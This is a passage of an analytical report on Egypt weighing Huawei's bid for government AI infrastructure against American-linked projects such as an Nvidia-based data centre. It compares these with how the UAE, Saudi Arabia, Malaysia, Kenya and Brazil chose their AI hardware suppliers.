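Cloud computing, data centres and semiconductors make up much of what Huawei offered, so a purchase from Huawei would fit the joint statement well. But neither the statement nor the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks mentions Huawei or the tender. The omission is weak evidence about the bid's chances, because the statement doesn't name any companies and Egypt would have weakened its bargaining position by publicly favouring one bidder while it could still negotiate with others.

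The passages on money are more concrete. The presidents welcomed the renewal and expansion of the two central banks' currency swap, but did not give the new amount. At Chinese prices, even the old amount would have covered Huawei's chips many times over. The presidents also encouraged banks in both countries to support digital projects. A Chinese bank that wanted to finance the data centres could cite that encouragement, though it is not a loan offer.

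The two sides also agreed to work more closely on law enforcement. This could be relevant because Huawei's offer includes software for the police, but the passage covers organised crime, counterterrorism and a planned extradition treaty, and does not mention surveillance equipment.

#### Egypt wants several partners

Hamzawy argues that Egypt is spreading its military and technology partnerships "without binding itself to a patron superpower". A few days before Xi arrived, for example, Chinese fighter jets trained over Egypt alongside Egypt's Western-made jets. On this view, Egypt is not trying to become China's main ally in the Middle East, as it was the Soviet Union's in the 1950s and 1960s.

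The joint statement supports this reading. In it, China praised Egypt's "principle of strategic balance", a polite way of accepting that Egypt will keep working closely with the United States. China would presumably have preferred a firmer commitment.

Hamzawy doesn't discuss the Huawei bid, and a country that wants several partners can still give any one contract to either side. But if Hamzawy is right, Egypt has little reason to promise all of its AI work to Huawei, or to shut Huawei out completely, unless Washington or Beijing penalises it heavily for working with both.

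### The Nvidia-based centre

On 8 September, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric signed an agreement in Cairo to set up a venture, Africa Data Centres Egypt. Vodafone and Cassava signed a related agreement the same day for an AI data centre within the larger project, according to Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. The communications minister, Raafat Hindy, announced the project on 9 September.

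| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| Vodafone Business, part of the British phone company | Provides cloud services and brings in business customers |
| Cassava Technologies, an African technology company | Runs the data centres, manages the relationship with Nvidia and rents out the accelerators |
| Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian manufacturer and builder | Builds the site and supplies its power, including substations and cables |

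Nvidia did not sign either agreement, as far as the reports show. Its technology will come through Cassava, its official cloud partner in Africa. A startup in Alexandria that wanted to train a model would rent time on the chips from Cassava and might never deal with Nvidia.

#### How big is it really?

The $1 billion value given in most headlines is the ministry's estimate for the finished project, with 200 megawatts of capacity. The first phase is much smaller, at 20 megawatts and $200 million. The companies have not said when they would start on the other 180 megawatts.

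The timing of the first phase is also a little unclear. Al Bayan's *مصر تخطط لإنشاء مركز لبيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي بكلفة مليار دولار* (2026), an Arabic report from the news agency AFP, describes a three-year first phase. The companies might need all three years, until 2029, to build 20 megawatts, or they might open the centre sooner and run it at that size until they expand. Huawei, by comparison, proposed to build the government's infrastructure in 12 months.

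The budget looks too small to fill the building with Nvidia's best chips. If each B300 needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 20 megawatts could run 10,000 of them. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, they would cost $400 million, twice the budget for the whole first phase. For 200 megawatts, the chips alone would cost about $4 billion.

There are two likely explanations. The AI data centre is only one part of the project, so ordinary servers may take up much of the space. Alternatively, the $200 million may mainly cover the building and its power supply, with Cassava or its customers buying the chips separately. In either case, the centre could open with much less computing power than 20 megawatts would allow.

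It could still easily surpass Huawei's offer. If the partners spent half of the first $200 million on chips, they could buy 2,500 B300s. They would need at most 480 of those to match the rated speed of Huawei's 2,008 chips.

The project would also be large by African standards. Williams cites an industry association's count of 360 megawatts of active data centre capacity in Africa. The first phase would increase that by about 5.6 per cent, and the full project by more than half. Williams gives the 5.6 per cent as a share of Africa's AI-ready capacity, but that seems to be a mistake, because the 360 megawatts include ordinary data centres. Only about 5 per cent of Africa's data centres are ready for AI, so Egypt's first phase might be about as large as all of the continent's existing AI-ready capacity.

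#### Financing, licences and construction

The three companies have signed, but the project still has a long way to go.

The $200 million is foreign investment that the ministry expects the project to attract. Reports of the signing do not name a lender or explain how the partners will divide the cost. The ministry also expects up to 200 direct jobs and 2,000 indirect ones, but these depend on the same investment.

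The coverage contains no report of anyone applying for or receiving the American export licence that the chips need. This is unsurprising, since the partners do not yet have a building for the chips.

Williams found no publicly reported construction milestones or customer contracts as of 7 November. The next signs of progress to look for are building permits, a grid connection agreement and visible work on the site.

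Cassava's record is a reason to expect delays. It promised Nvidia-powered capacity in South Africa by June 2025 but didn't start installing it until March 2026. In Egypt it will also depend on Elsewedy to finish the substations and cables, which often delay data centres. But Elsewedy is a partner in the venture, so delays would cost it more than they would cost an outside contractor.

### Did the deal "go to Washington"?

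The most quoted interpretation of these weeks is Lee's Alhurra article, headlined "Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington". Lee describes, in order, Huawei's bid, Washington's response, Xi's visit and Egypt's announcement of a $1 billion centre built on Nvidia technology. A reader could easily conclude that the Americans had won the contract Huawei wanted.

The companies' agreement on the Nvidia-based centre does not close the government tender or decide who wins it. Huawei was answering that tender, which covers military, surveillance and other public-sector systems, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. The Nvidia-based centre is a private business that will rent computing power to companies, so Egypt can have both the centre and the government systems.

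The centre isn't very American, either. A British company, an African one and an Egyptian one will build and run it. Nvidia will earn money from the chips, and the US government will decide whether Nvidia can ship them, but no report describes American officials arranging the deal.

Bloomberg, which broke the story of Huawei's bid, was more careful about the connection. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report through the Dutch news agency ANP, mentions the bid and Washington's promotion of a rival offer as background but does not describe the new centre as that offer.

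The dates also make it unlikely that the centre began as a reply to Huawei. The companies signed 13 days after Bloomberg's article. Three firms could hardly have agreed in that time on who would build, power and run a project worth up to $1 billion, so they had probably been negotiating for months. American officials may have known about Huawei's bid well before Bloomberg did and may have encouraged the partners to hurry, but there is no public evidence of either.

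#### What Lee gets right

Lee's broader argument is stronger than the headline. Alhurra's database of Chinese technology deals lists dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but the largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture. American companies have been signing far bigger deals for computing power. Lee concludes that Chinese technology in the region is "broader than it is deep", and Egypt's experience in September fits that description quite well. China signed many general agreements, but Nvidia was chosen for the one large AI project with named builders.

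But Lee also notes that much of the Chinese companies' work in the region is in surveillance and smart cities. Huawei and iFlytek offered Egypt this kind of work, and nothing announced since August would provide it instead. So, on Lee's evidence, the Nvidia-based centre is a poor guide to who will win the government contract.

#### Could the private centre replace part of the tender?

The two projects could still affect each other. Hindy said the Nvidia-based centre would strengthen data sovereignty by letting customers store and process data inside Egypt. If civilian ministries accept that, some might rent chips from Cassava instead of waiting for the state to build its own centre. The health ministry, for instance, could rent a few chips to check breast scans and pay only for the hours it used.

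The interior ministry and the armed forces would be much less willing to store their records on machines that a foreign company also rents to businesses. If the private centre opens on time, Egypt might therefore reduce the tender to military and police work, where Huawei's package is strongest and an American supplier would face the most awkward questions.

Huawei might not welcome this, because a smaller order would earn it less, and a foreign customer that used Ascend only for the police would do less to help it sell to hospitals and universities elsewhere.

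### American offers since September

Hindy also met an American consortium of data centre developers soon after Xi left, according to Lee, who cites Egyptian state media. This is probably the group connected with Heka Data. Telecompaper reported its idea for a data centre and AI hub on Egypt's submarine cables. The Egyptian newspaper Youm7 already linked Heka Data to the contest between the US and China on 3 September, when it tagged *مراكز بيانات الذكاء الاصطناعى.. لماذا تتنافس أمريكا والصين على السوق المصرية؟* (2026) with both Huawei and Heka Data.

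The meeting produced no known agreement. Treating the consortium as the rival bid that the State Department was trying to organise in August would be a mistake, because the department had approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and none of the reports connects those calls with the developers Hindy met. The developers' plan relied on the international cables, which would matter much more for selling computing power abroad than for running Egyptian police systems.

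#### A memorandum with Nvidia

By 24 September, the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on AI, computing, digital skills and startups, according to *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). No signing has come to light since, so the memorandum still counts as planned.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two sides hope to do and does not oblige either to buy or sell anything. This one may still go further than the training courses that technology companies often offer governments. In *"الاتصالات" وNVIDIA.. تعاون يتجاوز التدريب إلى بناء قدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, published in Youm7 on 27 September, El-Sayed (2026) argued that Hindy's meeting with Nvidia officials pointed towards building computing and AI capacity in Egypt. That is a journalist's reading of the agenda, and the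 two sides might still agree only on courses.

Training Egyptians would still benefit Nvidia. Huawei has spent years certifying Egyptian students on its equipment, and engineers tend to recommend what they know. If several thousand young Egyptians learned to program in CUDA, their future employers would have a reason to choose Nvidia's chips, whatever the government bought.

#### Rented accelerators from Etisalat

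On 16 November, Hindy attended the signing of a memorandum between the investment group M Empire, the foundation Startup Egypt and Etisalat Business, part of the phone company Etisalat Egypt. Under it, Etisalat Business will rent out accelerators over the internet and charge customers only for what they use, as the state television channel Nile News reported in *وزير الاتصالات يشهد توقيع مذكرة تفاهم ثلاثية* (2026). A small company could test an app on a few accelerators and rent more if people started using it.

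The service may not have started yet. Nile News said Etisalat Business was beginning to offer it, but chief executive Sherif El-Kholy said the company was still working on adding it to its range. The report mentions GPUs but doesn't name the chipmaker. "GPU" usually means a chip from Nvidia or AMD, though people in the industry sometimes use the word for any accelerator.

Hindy linked the service to the national AI strategy, which calls for more computing power for researchers and businesses. If Etisalat and Cassava both provide that power, the state will have less reason to build a large centre for startups itself. It would then need computing power mainly for uses that a shared commercial cloud handles badly.

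#### A $750 million project in the new capital

News of a much larger project came a day later. The American technology company Aedan Looking Glass and the property developer Magnom Properties plan to build a $750 million AI and data centre in the New Administrative Capital, the government district east of Cairo, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026). The headline calls both companies American, but the article describes Magnom as Saudi-backed.

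The announcement describes a partnership between two companies. It does not show that they have a customer, a lender or an export licence, and a contract with the Egyptian state would be separate. For now the project, like the others, has only been announced, although $750 million is about ten times what Huawei's chips would cost at Chinese prices.

A data centre in the new capital would be close to the offices most likely to need one, because many ministries have moved there. If the two companies build it, they could eventually compete for some of the government's work. But distance matters very little inside one city, and a ministry would care far more about who held the keys and the administrator accounts.

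Egypt has kept up its contacts with China over the same months. On the day of the Etisalat signing, Nile News also carried a headline about an Egyptian-Chinese investment forum, where the head of the Suez Canal Economic Zone was taking part in a round table. Chinese investment in the zone covers many industries and may have no connection with AI, but there is no sign that the Nvidia announcements have damaged Egypt's wider relationship with China.

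### Where does the tender stand?

The latest reports on the bid itself are from September. On 1 September, Al-Monitor described it as a bid to supply chips for Egyptian government systems. Neither Bloomberg on 9 September nor Lee on 13 September reported a decision. On 8 November, Williams still referred to reported competition between Chinese and American companies for data centre contracts and did not name a winner.

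The lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. The public learned of Huawei's offer because a journalist saw private documents, and the Egyptian government doesn't seem to have discussed it openly. If a security agency is the buyer, it could sign a contract, reject the bid or abandon the project without announcing it.

A signed contract would probably become known eventually, because such a large delivery would be hard to hide and American officials would be watching closely. People familiar with Washington's plans talked to Bloomberg about the bid in August, so they might well talk about an award. A rejection would be easier to hide, because nothing would be delivered.

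#### Why might Egypt be waiting?

Egypt hasn't explained the wait, and a few months is not unusual for a complicated government purchase. Officials might also want more time for practical reasons.

They may want to finish the national data centre strategy first, especially now that private companies are promising to supply some of the same customers.

They may also be hoping for a better American offer. Since 30 November, an American consortium has been able to ask the US export programme to support Egypt's project specifically. It would still need time to apply, and Egypt would have to keep the tender open or agree to negotiate outside it.

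Huawei's chip schedule gives Egypt another reason to wait. A buyer that signed in August would have committed to the 950DT, a chip that hardly anyone had used. By spring, if Huawei keeps to its schedule, Egyptian officials could ask Chinese customers how well the 950DT works, and perhaps get the faster 960DT for the same price.

Waiting also has disadvantages. The price of the 950DT rose sharply over the summer, and China's proposed export controls could add another approval to the project. Meanwhile, Egyptian researchers have very little computing power. If the government accepted Huawei's 12-month plan in January 2027, the infrastructure would be ready in January 2028 at the earliest.

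## How have other countries chosen between American and Chinese AI hardware?

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia chose American chips in very large numbers, and promised to avoid Huawei to get them. Malaysia backed away from a Huawei project within a day, and an American-backed data centre in Kenya stalled over money and electricity. Brazil is building one machine with each side. By early December 2026, nobody had confirmed the delivery of a Huawei Ascend system to a foreign customer.

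| Country | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Huawei offer of a few thousand 910Bs, 2025 | No known sale |
| Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend units by 2026, announced in May 2025 | Announcement withdrawn, interest since revived |
| UAE | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, approved in November 2025 | No licence needed for approved buyers since July |
| Saudi Arabia | The same number for Humain, approved on the same day | Licences still needed |
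| Kenya | $1 billion Microsoft and G42 centre, announced in May 2024 | Stalled, with no known construction |
| Brazil | Two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American | Both in progress |

### Huawei's first offers abroad

Before it bid in Egypt, Huawei tried to sell Ascend chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In mid-2025 it offered possible buyers there the 910B, an older chip that it later listed as an option for Egypt's inference clusters. Each offer was for a few thousand chips at most, according to Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* (2025), which relayed a Bloomberg report based on about six unnamed people. Huawei also offered remote access to a system in China built with the better 910C. It wasn't ready to export that chip because it had too few and was supplying Chinese companies first.

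In the UAE, possible customers including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence showed no interest. The state of the Thai talks was unclear. Saudi Arabia looked more promising. One person described Huawei's talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority as "advanced", but the authority wouldn't comment. More than a year later, The Next Web reported that Huawei had still not completed a sale abroad.

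The Gulf states had little reason to buy Huawei's 910B chips. They had just signed deals for more than a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years. Hawkins and colleagues described a plan that allowed the UAE alone 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. Adding 3,000 910Bs would have increased one year's supply by only 0.6 per cent, even if each of these older chips had been as good as a new Nvidia one. Washington had also just warned that using the 910B could break American export law, so even a small order from Huawei might have put the Nvidia deals at risk.

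Huawei also had few chips to sell abroad, because Chinese companies wanted over a million AI chips in 2025, more than it could make. It had reportedly obtained 2.9 million pieces of 910B silicon from TSMC, which may be why it could spare any 910Bs. But a 910C contains two of those pieces, so every two 910Bs sent to Thailand could have left customers in China with one fewer 910C.

Egypt is more likely to buy from Huawei than the Gulf states were. It has no million-chip agreement with Washington to protect, and Huawei has offered it a newer chip together with software that the police could use. Huawei's 2025 offers, as far as the reports show, were for chips or remote computing alone.

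### Malaysia

In May 2025, shortly after the American warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". Malaysia would install 3,000 units by 2026, and DeepSeek would make one of its models available. Within a day, Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explaining why, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*. A "unit" could mean a chip or a whole server, but Firstpost describes the deal as one for about 3,000 chips, roughly 50% more than Huawei offered Egypt.

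David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had reacted to the speech by writing on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". Malaysia's investment ministry said the country would comply with all applicable export controls, but asserted its sovereign right to make its own policy. The most likely explanation for Malaysia's retreat is that Washington forced it, though Malaysian officials didn't say so.

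Malaysia had more to lose from a quarrel with the United States than it stood to gain from 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Oracle and other American companies were planning huge data centres there and wanted to fill them with Nvidia's best chips. American officials were also drafting new controls for countries they suspected of letting chips through to China, and Malaysia was high on their list.

Huawei said in 2025 that it had not shipped any Ascend chips to Malaysia, and the Malaysian government distanced itself from what it treated as a private company's project. This retreat did not win Malaysia lasting favour with Washington. In June 2026 its customs officers seized a $13 million shipment of chips that was about to be re-exported, the kind of policing Washington had asked for, but the American rule of November 2026 still added Malaysia to the countries that need a licence. By September the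 government was leaning towards Huawei again, this time for the 910C.

Egypt had less to lose than Malaysia when Huawei made its bid, because American companies had hardly invested in Egyptian AI. The Nvidia-based centre has changed that. Washington can now delay a project worth up to $1 billion that Egypt's communications minister has publicly announced, so Egypt would have more reason to heed American objections to Huawei than it did in August.

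### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states got far more American AI hardware than any other country in the region, and the UAE in particular gave a lot in return.

#### What they gave

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. In about 2024, G42 promised American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies, according to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The promise cleared the way for Microsoft to invest in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate itself completely from China.

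In March 2025 the UAE also pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, more than twice the size of Egypt's economy. The Emirati ambassador to Washington listed data centres, chip factories and critical minerals among the investments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). The UAE may never spend the full amount, but the pledge helped it make its case for more chips.

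Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, which was the kingdom's main concession on hardware. This was easier than what G42 had agreed to, because Humain was a young company with little Chinese equipment to remove. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was also in Washington to deepen economic ties the week the chips were approved.

#### What they got

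On 19 November 2025 Washington let the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which combine B300 accelerators with CPUs. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not set them out. Each approval covered at least 70 times the rated computing power of Huawei's offer to Egypt. At $40,000 a chip, 35,000 would cost $1.4 billion.

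*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes such sales as part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The approved number of chips is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how many are running. G42 (2025) said the approval would help move its projects from planning to deployment. The largest is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. Its power demand is about 250 times that of Huawei's project in Egypt.

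In July 2026 Washington went further for the UAE. Until then the country had been in groups D:3 and D:4, the same two restricted groups as Egypt. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved it to A:5, a group made up mostly of close American allies. The change did not open the door to every Emirati buyer, though:

- Government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence. State-owned companies can't do so automatically.
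- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do the same until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply to keep the privilege, unless they have become American companies.
- Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, can supply their own Emirati data centres without licences.
- Anyone else can apply, and the Commerce Secretary should decide within 30 days.

The official reasons were mostly about security. The UAE had helped the United States during its strikes on Iran earlier in the year, runs its own export controls, and hosts an American officer who checks where sensitive goods go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cited the UAE's renewed promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

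Few countries could copy this. The UAE is the only member of its new group that doesn't belong to the international export control regimes, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026). Saudi Arabia and even Israel are still outside the group.

### Kenya

Kenya's case should worry American diplomats most, because the project there stalled even though the United States faced no rival Chinese bid.

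Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya in May 2024, while President William Ruto was visiting Washington. G42 would lead construction at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, where Kenya generates geothermal power. The centre would run Microsoft's cloud. Quartz reported that the first phase was to use about 100 megawatts and open in 2026, and that the site might eventually reach 1 gigawatt. American supporters saw the project as a counterweight to Chinese technology companies in Africa.

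The developers had not broken ground by September 2025, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*. In May 2026 Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying that Kenya would have to cut off power to half the country to switch on the centre.

At most, that is true of the full project. Semafor puts Kenya's installed capacity at about 3,000 megawatts and Global Finance at 3,840, so a gigawatt would be between a quarter and a third of the total. It could be closer to half of what the grid can deliver, since some power stations are always under repair or short of water. But the first phase, a tenth of the full project, needed only about 3 per cent of installed capacity. A shortage of electricity explains why Kenya couldn't have the full project it had advertised, but it is a poor explanation for why nobody started the first phase.

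A disagreement over payment explains that better. Microsoft wanted the Kenyan government to guarantee a yearly payment for computing capacity, and the government didn't agree, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Kenya would have had to pay for a fixed amount of computing whether or not its ministries and companies used it. It makes sense for a supplier to want that guarantee in a market with few large customers, and for a government with little money to refuse it.

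Accounts of the project's status differ. Global Finance calls it abandoned, but Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said Ruto's remark was about the country's energy problem and did not mean the project was off. In August 2026 Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended. A month later the headline of Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project". Kenya has also discussed a more realistically sized 60-megawatt centre with a local developer, EcoCloud.

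### Brazil

Brazil has avoided choosing between American and Chinese hardware. One of its two AI supercomputers is Chinese and the other is American, so neither supplier can cut off all of the country's computing power. The drawback is some duplication, since Brazil needs engineers who understand both systems.

The Chinese machine probably isn't an Ascend export, because in June Huawei had no known Ascend sales abroad and, Patrick reported, was still only considering sales in Latin America.

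Egypt may end up with a similar arrangement without having planned it. If the government accepted Huawei's bid and the Nvidia-based centre also opened, the state would use a Chinese system and businesses would use an American one. Unlike Brazil, Egypt would then depend on a single supplier for its most sensitive work.

### Has Huawei exported any Ascend chips since August?

Nobody has confirmed an export of the hardware since Bloomberg reported the Egyptian bid. Huawei has instead made progress in renting out computing power, which it was already trying to do in 2025.

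ServerNews reports that the cluster in southern China that serves foreign customers is in Shantou, next to a station where China Telecom's submarine cables come ashore. It calls the business "token export".

The Ascend 950 cloud service that went on sale overseas on 30 November is also meant for training. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, TechNode reported. Reliability matters because DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on earlier Ascend chips. A foreign government could now rent time on the service to check Huawei's figures before buying anything, if it accepted the American legal risk and sent only data that it didn't mind processing in China.

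### Is China's reach in the Middle East wide but shallow?

Lee's Alhurra article called China's technology ties in the region broad but not deep, and gives examples from Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In 2020 Huawei agreed to develop AI for Saudi Arabia that reads and understands Arabic. Alibaba works on Saudi smart cities, and SenseTime, a facial recognition company, helped with AI systems for a Riyadh entertainment festival. In 2023 Baidu signed research partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving cars in both countries. The largest agreement with a published value, SenseTime's $206 million joint venture, is worth about a seventh of the cost of 35,000 GB300s.

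The US government funds Alhurra, so its article concluding that American companies are winning calls for a little caution. The comparison seems sound, because the American approvals are official and very large. But many of the Chinese deals have secret terms, so the comparison might leave out the biggest one. The database results Lee cites also come from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which can afford American chips more easily than almost any other country, so those results may be a poor guide to Egypt or Kenya.

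The headline of Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026) was less dismissive. The site also reported in September that Saudi Arabia had turned to a Chinese developer, MiniMax, for an Arabic AI model. Humain's promise not to buy Huawei equipment evidently hasn't kept Chinese AI out of the country.

El Kadi (2025), in *Local Agency Is Shaping China's Digital Footprint in the Gulf*, credits Chinese companies' success in the Gulf to low prices, training, state-backed finance and flexibility, much the same factors that helped Huawei in Egypt. When Saudi Arabia wanted more data stored inside the country, Alibaba became the first large cloud company to enter the market. American companies have adapted too, and El Kadi found that both American and Chinese firms comply with local laws when governments demand users' data. In El Kadi's account, the Gulf states have largely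 decided for themselves how closely to work with each side.

The argument that China's offer suits poorer countries better rests mainly on free models. Eric Olander told CNN that a cheap model from DeepSeek or Moonshot may be more useful to developers there than a slightly better American one that needs an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud. He expects AI to develop like mobile phones, where Apple takes most of the profit and other companies have most of the users. China is also organising politically around open models. By September, 29 countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, had joined the AI cooperation organisation that Xi launched in July, according to the CNN analysis in Egypt Independent. More than two dozen countries and the European Union had joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains.

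Olander is probably right about the models, since anyone can download one. The argument doesn't apply to chips. Liang reported that the 910C had sold out in China by late August, and no poorer country is known to have received an Ascend system. For now, a country that adopts a free Chinese model will most likely run it on American accelerators. Lee's description therefore fits the hardware well but the models badly. If Egypt signed with Huawei and the chips arrived, that would be the first good evidence that China's reach in hardware was deepening.

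### What decided these cases, and where does Egypt fit?

Money had the most influence on these choices, mostly through what a country could offer beyond the price of the chips. Egypt can't match the UAE's investment pledge, but it doesn't need to. A few hundred of Nvidia's best chips would match what Huawei has offered, and an American supplier could provide them without a major deal between governments. Kenya's experience is a more useful warning for Egypt. If the partners in Egypt's Nvidia-based centre struggle to find customers, they may ask the state to guarantee a minimum payment, and Egypt is already heavily in debt.

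A shortage of electricity stops very large projects but barely affects small ones. Africa Confidential argues that control of power, minerals and governance will shape AI in Africa more than computing power itself, but that argument does not apply to Huawei's 4 megawatts in Egypt. Even the first phase of the Nvidia-based centre would need only a fifth of the electricity that Kenya's first phase did, and Egypt's grid is much larger. If Egypt built all seven of its planned mega data centres, it would come closer to Kenya's problem, but it would be short of affordable gas more than of power stations.

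Egypt now faces roughly the same licence requirements as the UAE did before July. The Emirati case shows that a country can leave the restricted groups and that Washington has no general objection to a friendly country's armed forces using its chips. An American offer to Egypt could therefore, in principle, include military work. But the UAE got licence-free chips only about two years after G42 broke with Huawei, a period that included a great deal of spending and a war.

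Egypt has been an American security partner for decades, which should help it get a licence, but the experience of Israel and Saudi Arabia suggests that close security ties alone don't earn a country the best treatment. Washington might also ask for a promise on Huawei, as it did in the Gulf. That would be much harder for Egypt than it was for Humain, because Egypt's state phone company hosts Huawei's cloud and its telephone networks already contain Huawei equipment. Egypt could much more easily accept a narrower promise to keep Huawei away from any building with American chips.

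The one advantage Huawei claims over all its competitors is speed, and it has promised Egypt a finished system in 12 months. G42 got its first approval to buy chips six months after the UAE signed its framework agreement with Washington, and Kenya has waited more than two years for a building. But Egyptian officials have no foreign customer they could ask whether Huawei delivers on time.
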